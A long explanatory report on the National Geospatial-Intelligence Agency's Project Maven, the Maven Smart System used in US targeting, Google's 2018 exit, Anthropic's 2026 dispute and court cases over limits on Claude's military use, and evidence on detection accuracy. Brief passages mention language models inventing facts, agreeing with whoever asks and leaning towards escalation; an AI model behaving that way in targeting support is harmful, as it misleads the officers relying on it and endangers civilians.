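# The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Project Maven and the Accreditation of Military AI Models

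## What Project Maven is and how it came to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the United States agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the armed forces, policymakers and other intelligence services. Since January 2023 it has also run the image-recognition part of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with drone video and became the country's best-known military use of AI. Analysts and commanders now use Maven's output in war. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether anyone has tested that output well enough for the decisions based on it, partly because several offices have held pieces of the program under names that differ by a word or two.

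NGA began in 1996 as the National Imagery and Mapping Agency and took its present name in 2003. It is part of both the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the intelligence community. It has about 14,500 civilian, military and contractor employees, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They produce geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on Earth. Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* that the agency makes charts for ships and aircraft, assessed flood damage in western Alaska after a typhoon, and keeps staff at all the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or in a field such as transport.

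### Why the Pentagon founded Maven

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than the military had trained analysts to watch. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Precise figures for the military's backlog are not public, so the explainer uses one from the satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts, more than twice NGA's whole workforce, and the military collects far more than Maxar does.

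Fatigue made the shortage worse. Cameron Stanley, who once led Project Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in a March 2026 demonstration that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. He said the early aim was for software to point analysts to the places worth looking at (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

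In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon better known as Project Maven, in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan led it, and Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer whom CSIS calls the founding director, ran its daily work. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main industrial partner. The fullest account is journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare*, published in March 2026. It draws on more than 200 interviews with Maven's insiders and opponents, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

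### How people make and use a computer-vision model

Maven's central technique is computer vision, software that trains on labelled images and then finds and classifies objects in new ones. To label an image, a person draws a box round each object of interest and gives it a class, such as small car, cargo truck or tugboat, from a fixed list. The finished model can output only the classes on that list, so it labels any other kind of object as the closest listed class or misses it.

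xView, a public dataset of satellite imagery, gives an idea of the labour involved. NGA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, released it in 2018, and Darius Lam and colleagues described it in a paper that year. It holds about a million labelled objects across some 1,400 square kilometres, in 60 classes that include fishing vessels, excavators, storage tanks and damaged buildings. Each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a car is roughly fifteen pixels long. Buildings and small cars make up a large share of the labels, so a model has far fewer examples of the rarer classes to learn from.

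Developers then train the model, a neural network, which is in effect a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image and puts out boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. A training program measures how far those boxes are from the ones people drew, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Developers keep some of the labelled images out of training and use them afterwards to test the model.

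Then the model runs on new imagery. Whoever deploys it picks a cut-off score, and each box that scores above it becomes a detection, which identifies a kind of object and its location in the image. Suppose a scene contains 100 trucks and the model marks 120 objects as trucks, 90 of them correctly. It has found 90 per cent of the trucks (its recall), and 75 per cent of its detections are right (its precision). A lower cut-off would find more trucks but usually produce more false alarms.

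Precision also depends on how common the object is. In an equally cluttered scene with only 10 trucks, the same model would find about 9 and still raise about 30 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 23 per cent. Without further tests, a score from one set of images is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform over a large, mostly empty area, in a different season or with a different sensor.

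Analysts check the model's detections, reject the wrong ones and add objects it missed. Their corrections can serve as labels for training the next version. The objectives in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* include more analyst feedback to models and a better way of turning the observations that analysts already record into labels. This feedback probably works better for false alarms than for missed objects. Analysts can see and delete the box around a false alarm, but a missed object has no box, and an analyst who looks mainly at the boxes may never notice it.

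All this takes many labels, which NGA buys. At a breakfast with reporters in August 2024, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, presented a pilot scheme for accrediting AI models and announced what he called the largest data-labelling effort in the US government (Federal News Network, 2024). NGA issued the tender, named Sequoia, on 30 September, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years (NGA, 2024). The ceiling is the most that the government may order, and actual spending may be much lower. For comparison, a news item reposted on NGA's website put worldwide spending on data labelling two years earlier at about $800 million.

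NGA awarded the data-labelling contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, then a five-year-old startup (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). The company said the work would include efforts associated with Maven (GovConWire, *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*). In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence brought in a subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks. The two companies intend to keep label accuracy at 95 per cent (Edwards, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, 2026).

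That 95 per cent figure comes from the companies and describes the labels, not the models trained on them. Label errors still affect testing. If one label in twenty in a test set is wrong, a flawless model will appear to be wrong on about 5 per cent of the objects, and a model that has learned the labellers' habitual mistakes will score better than it should.

NGA also buys finished analysis. Under its Luno contracts, companies use their own computer vision to analyze commercial imagery for subjects such as ship movements, and sell the results to the agency. For one of these contracts, Luno A, NGA (2024) selected ten vendors and set a ceiling of $290 million over five years.

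### The transfer of 2022 and 2023

For its first five years, Maven stayed in the office of the under secretary for intelligence. The Biden administration's budget request for fiscal year 2023, which reached Congress at the end of March 2022, proposed moving Maven's imagery work to NGA. In April, Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, Whitworth's predecessor, told an industry symposium that the agency would receive "labeled data, AI algorithms, test and evaluation capabilities, and the platform" (Breaking Defense, 2022). The test and evaluation capabilities matter most for the question of testing, because the agency that developed the imagery models would also have the means of evaluating them.

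The work outside GEOINT went to the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), and the under secretary for intelligence kept broad oversight, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon remains mum on Project Maven as transition is held up* (2022). CDAO and NGA divided responsibility for the Maven Smart System (MSS), Palantir's software that shows detections and other data on one map and supports targeting. According to CSIS, CDAO paid for the software's licences and managed its text-based functions, while NGA produced the computer-vision models whose detections appeared in it.

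The Pentagon had planned for NGA to take over by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October 2022. Congress had not agreed on a full budget by then and instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending at the previous level and keeps agencies from funding new initiatives. The transfer stalled. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that on 25 October Margaret Palmieri, CDAO's deputy head, called the resolution "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". She was complaining about the timing of the money and did not suggest that Congress objected to the split itself.

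President Biden signed the full-year spending law on 29 December 2022. NGA says it received Maven's GEOINT work in January 2023, while the NGA Office of Inspector General says operational control changed in December 2022. The agency then spent nine months writing requirements and collecting approvals. It designated NGA Maven a program of record effective 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). A program of record is an approved acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget, so the designation made the imagery work more permanent than a special project.

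The inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon later examined how NGA had handled Maven since taking it over. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, dated 10 February 2026, credited NGA with significant progress in bringing Maven into its own analysis and getting it to the military. It also found that NGA had no formal process for setting priorities and standards among Maven's present and future AI capabilities, and recommended that NGA write one. The evaluation's entry on the federal oversight website shows this single recommendation as still open. The full evaluation is secret. Its stated objective was to assess integration and fielding, and its public summary contains no error rates, so the summary is evidence about NGA's management but offers little about whether the models are accurate.

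### The memo of March 2026 and the present division of work

In a memo of 9 March 2026 that DefenseScoop obtained, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, directed officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. This was a second designation, separate from NGA's. Oversight of MSS was to move from NGA to CDAO within 30 days. The under secretary for research and engineering was to replace NGA as the authorizing official, who can accept a system's security risks and let it run on military networks. Contracts with Palantir would go through an existing Army agreement. The under secretary could adjust the timetable if any of these steps threatened to interrupt service to users.

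Feinberg gave several reasons, among them stable funding and "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". The standards were a promise for the future, although MSS was already in wide use. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that MSS lacked formal training because it was not a program of record, and that the designation would prompt the armed services to organise training and maintenance. She also thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it.

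Press reports often conflate MSS with NGA Maven. The order covered MSS, but a Reuters account in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, describes the memo as moving oversight of "Maven" out of NGA, which a reader could easily take to mean the whole program. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing would change for NGA's own Maven, though she intended to check. In agency testimony to Congress sixteen days after the memo, Markham likewise described NGA Maven as a current NGA program, with more than 30,000 active users, millions of detections and more than 40 tools incorporated from the services and combatant commands.

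The transfer of MSS is far along. By August the Pentagon had appointed an MSS program director, Army Col. Molly Solsbury, inside CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) confirms that MSS sits under the renamed office.

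Its formal status is less clear. In August an official said that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command-and-control software. On 22 September Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the end-of-year deadline as a target. Vincent, writing on 24 November, mentioned the directive to make MSS a program of record but did not report that the department had done so. None of these accounts establishes whether the security authorization and the Palantir contracts have been transferred. A source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the director, and department spokespeople declined to name the current one.

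From what can be pieced together, NGA still runs NGA Maven, including its labels, computer-vision models and their detections, while the former CDAO oversees MSS, the software through which many commanders see those detections. An officer who acts on a detection on the MSS map depends on both the models and the software. One would look to NGA for evidence that the model finds what it should, but evidence that the combined system, with the other data it brings together, works for its users would have to come from the office that now oversees MSS.

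## Suppliers that set limits: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Private companies built much of what an officer sees on the MSS map, and two of them have refused to work on the Pentagon's terms. Google left Project Maven after its employees objected. Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied the language functions of MSS, would not drop two limits on their use, and the Pentagon barred it as a supplier.

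### Google's contract and the protest

Google joined Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology firm that works for government agencies. It supplied machine-learning software and cloud computing for models meant to identify vehicles and other objects in drone video. The technology site Gizmodo made the work public in March 2018. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

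Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth $9 million. *Google Plans Not to Renew Its Contract for Project Maven* (Kate Conger, Gizmodo, 2018) described internal emails that put it at $15 million or more. Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

Some of the people who labelled images for the project did not know they were helping to train a military system, and the task did not include that information. Lee Fang reported in The Intercept in February 2019 that Google had used Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing company that paid its online workers little, in some cases about a dollar an hour.

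Google's salaried employees did know, and they had more power to object. In an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed when The New York Times reported on the letter in April 2018, and the number later passed 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

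Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that the military could easily use the software to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They also argued that Google could not pass its moral responsibility on to its customers, and that the work would damage public trust in the company and make it harder to recruit. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on autonomous weapons, published a letter of support that more than a thousand academics signed. The academics feared that software that finds objects for analysts was a short step from software that picks targets with little human review. They wanted Google to leave Maven and to back a treaty against autonomous weapons.

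On 1 June Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the employees had demanded. The main purpose of software that helps an analyst find trucks in a video is arguably not to injure people or directly help injure them, so the principles might have allowed a contract like Maven.

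### The case against withdrawing

Robert Work, who had set up Maven, said in June 2018 that the employees had thought about the harm the analysis might do and ignored the lives it might save. He also thought Google was inconsistent in leaving Maven after opening an AI centre in China. Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven and by then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters in August 2019 that he did not want potential adversaries to have a fully AI-enabled force while the United States had none.

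Both replies rest on the argument that the military will use AI whoever supplies it, so if the best engineers leave, the tools will be worse and there will be more mistakes. The strength of this argument depends on how good the replacements are. It also holds only if better tools mean less harm overall. A more accurate model should make each strike less likely to hit the wrong thing, but it may also make many more strikes possible.

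In 2019 Shanahan said that ethical questions had not come up every day at Maven, because people were reviewing detections and no weapons were involved, but he planned to hire an ethicist for his new centre. That November he called the break with Google a canary in the coal mine, and thought it better that the break had come before a crisis than during one.

### What followed Google's exit

Maven continued with other companies. Anduril, a weapons startup, took on Maven work, and Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had received subcontracts. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in 2024 let the Pentagon extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS.

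Clarifai, a New York image-recognition company, joined Maven early and stayed. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, an employee, wrote an open letter asking Matt Zeiler, the chief executive, to set ethical limits. Zeiler then told a company meeting that Clarifai's technology would probably contribute to autonomous weapons one day, and O'Sullivan resigned, as Cade Metz recounted in *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?* (The New York Times, 2019).

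In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The defense secretary adopted a version of these principles in February 2020. Under the reliability principle, the most relevant to testing, each system should have a well-defined use, and the department should test it for that use throughout its life. The Pentagon asked for the principles within months of the protest, and the board's chair, Eric Schmidt, had once run Google. The protest may have prompted the request, but the evidence is mostly timing. The department was also writing its first AI strategy in 2018 and might well have wanted principles anyway.

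Later campaigns by technology workers achieved less. In February 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract for Army headsets, but Microsoft kept it. Google dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. According to CSIS, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX had all agreed by mid-2026 to supply their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

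### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had reached those networks before any other leading AI company. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there, and MSS came to depend on the model. The most detailed public account of what went wrong is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

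Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits, because it could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a use. The department did not object for a long time. With the limits in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

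That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on somewhat different grounds. He objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance mainly because he thought AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, though he also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Neither limit covered targeting in which a person decides on each strike. Amodei wrote in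 February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department and that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until the evening of 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. As Lin pointed out, invoking the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

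Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defense.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, that the company had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Media reports in the court record linked the last complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*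 (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

The department's concern does not depend on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This seems right, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that nobody will withdraw it over a disputed contract term. But the department could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

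Shanahan, who had disagreed with Google in 2018, was more sympathetic to Anthropic. In social media posts in February 2026, he called Anthropic's limits reasonable and said that language models were not ready for use in fully autonomous weapons.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. One of them, section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, and that the company should have had a hearing first. She noted that on 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said "we are very close here". She wrote that the department could still choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this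 broad.

Part of her reasoning concerned testing. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot alter it or shut it down, and to update it, Anthropic must train and deliver a new one. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain why such tests would miss hidden biases or a decline in performance. The court's order is evidence that the department tests language models, but it gives no results, so it does not show how well they perform.

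The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training, not a hidden switch, but reasoned that the department would need new versions, each carrying whatever limits Anthropic had trained into it. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, Bot Mutiny reported.

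Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and subversion, and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted her. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

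The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. In practice, Anthropic stays out of the department's supply chain. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

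### Which models MSS uses now

The Pentagon moved work off Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael said that all the MSS work had moved "months ago", along with about 90 per cent of the department's classified use of Anthropic's models. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

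In a television interview on 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave the fullest list of replacements: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose among them. Sankar said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said MSS users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

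Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, because Sankar's company sells the software and Michael wrote the memo against Anthropic. Neither gave error rates, and users can like a model and find it fast even if it is no more accurate. The claim that the work continued is easier to believe, since MSS had more than 100,000 users in September, by the count Harper reported, up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

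### How the two cases compare

Google's employees objected to a contract that management had signed and at first defended. At Anthropic, the objection came from management, which wanted to keep its military business. In March, a group of employees from rivals Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

Google's employees opposed any help with warfare, including the image analysis that later became NGA Maven. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons. Claude still played a part in targeting. Anthropic's models stayed in MSS during the war with Iran, and CSIS credits MSS with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours.

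Neither refusal stopped the Pentagon from doing what the supplier objected to. Google's exit gave Palantir an opening and may have helped produce the ethics principles of 2020. Anthropic's refusal led the department to use several language models instead of one, though the switch was difficult. Michael had said, in remarks that CSIS quoted, that fitting a model into classified systems takes "a lot of work". No public evidence shows that the department had used Claude for either of the two prohibited purposes or has since used another model for them, so it is hard to tell whether the limits ever prevented anything.

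Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare, however, wrote into a contract the company's judgement, after testing its model, that it was not reliable enough for that use. Under "any lawful use" terms, a developer can still give such a warning, but it does not bind the department, which has to decide from its own tests whether a model is good enough.

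## How Maven is used in targeting, and what is known of the results

Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven's daily work, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and get the coordinates for a strike. He had hoped Google would build it. When Google left the project, he took the idea to Palantir, and the result was MSS, as Katrina Manson recounted in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

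### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked on a road. The video reaches MSS along with many other kinds of data, such as radar images, intercepted communications, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the MSS of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

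A computer-vision model scans the video and puts a yellow box round the launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Before acting, US forces also need positive identification, which means establishing that the object is what they think it is. A user can then select the launcher as a target, and MSS ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said these steps used to require eight or nine separate systems.

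Public demonstrations spend little time on how targets are approved. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a former senior defense official said that someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. MSS passes the request up this chain but does not replace it.

People decide whether the label is right, whether the target is lawful and worth hitting, and when to fire. The software influences these decisions by first determining which objects to mark with a box and which weapons to list at the top.

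Many targets, including bases, depots and other fixed sites, come from a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains, not from detections. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. MSS handles these targets too. During planning for the Iran war, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, The Washington Post reported. A fixed site is easy to find, so the main risk is that its entry is out of date, whereas the main risk with a parked launcher is that the model mislabels or misses it.

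### What the language models add

Language models work mostly on information that MSS already holds. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft possible courses of action. For example, an analyst might ask in plain English where the launchers seen at one site each night go in the morning.

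Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several such tools. Maven Threads works with documents a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets non-programmers build and test functions that run on a language model. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is notoriously slow work.

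Accounts conflict on how far these models choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. Manson also said that language models speed up the process around a decision but do not find the objects. This second account fits what is known of the tools better, though a model that affects which points an officer examines first will still have some effect on which become targets.

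Language models are also harder to test than detectors, because there is no single right answer against which to check a proposed course of action. Manson mentioned that language models invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is asking, and that in several studies they leaned towards escalation.

### Exercises, wars and the evidence on speed

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed MSS for targeting through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In an early trial in 2020, a program scanned satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. Once they had, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). In later exercises, companies revised their software every 90 days and soldiers then tested it, first in simulations and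 eventually with live fire at practice targets.

The best-known figure on speed comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She wrote that the corps' targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that earlier cell, which dealt with targets that had to be hit quickly, as the most efficient in US military history.

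Probasco does not say whether the corps matched the other cell in targets per hour, minutes per target or something else, and she gives no data for either cell. She considered it inappropriate to publish details of the system because it was in operational use. The comparison is also between an exercise, in which the organisers had chosen the targets, and a war. It is decent evidence that MSS saves a great deal of labour, but it does not establish a hundredfold gain or show how often either cell was wrong.

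Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, whether to strike a target or dismiss it. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, including all checks.

The corps took the system to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson said in the Carnegie podcast that the models performed poorly at first because nobody had adapted them to snow or to the tanks used in that war. The team gathered more satellite imagery, had companies retrain the models overnight, and used the long Russian column heading for Kyiv as training data. The team then passed locations to the Ukrainians, sometimes within seconds of finding them. The Americans called these locations "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

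In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. It had also helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Moore said people checked the AI's output at every step. In a 2023 exercise, Central Command had tried software that recommended weapons and the order of an attack, and she said it often did worse than people.

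The Iran war, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, was far larger. According to CSIS, 1,000 or more targets were struck in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before MSS, though CSIS does not give the earlier figure. Harper reported that Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to the software. According to the Israeli military, the United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists before the war. The first day's total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has also said that the system could process about 1,000 targets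 a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Both claims describe a fivefold gain and both come through Manson, so they may well be the same estimate. They also concern targets processed, which were not necessarily struck or correctly chosen.

Demand for MSS has grown. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026, and the number has roughly doubled since the war began. The ceiling on the Pentagon's 2024 contract with Palantir has more than doubled from the initial $480 million. The department has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. NATO bought a version in 2025 that reached full operation in June 2026, and Poland signed a contract in November.

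### How accurate the detections are

The only widely quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In bad weather such as snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) brought these figures back into the debate, but developers have had more than two years to retrain Maven's models since then, so the figures are a poor guide to its current error rate.

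The percentages were also incomplete when they were new, because they seem to measure recall, which leaves out false alarms. Maven may still have helped the corps despite the 24-point gap, since the software can scan imagery that no analyst would have had time to open. A more useful test would compare analysts working with and without the software, on the same images and with the same deadline, and count both misses and false alarms.

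Soldiers noticed some of the failures. Probasco heard that performance had dropped when the weather changed and that developers working alongside the troops had improved the model. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Soldiers therefore discovered some of the models' limits during use, and a falling detection rate is easier to miss when no engineer is present.

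More recent evidence is mainly descriptive. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on drones, where the model has to run on the aircraft itself. Developers had adapted Maven's models to recognise Chinese destroyers, and the models sometimes did, but the software arrived late and was hard to fit to different drones. Some planners would accept more errors at sea, arguing that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone and that almost anything still there would be hostile. The same model would put many more civilians at risk in a city.

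### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media have reported at least 175 dead, most of them children.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States carried out the strike. It found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective, and that the strike amounted to the war crime of an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, and US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told a House committee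 in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but in September the US government had still not claimed responsibility.

The Pentagon has its own inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that investigators submitted their findings to the command in April but that the command had not released them by July. The explanation of how the school became a target therefore comes largely from unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry.

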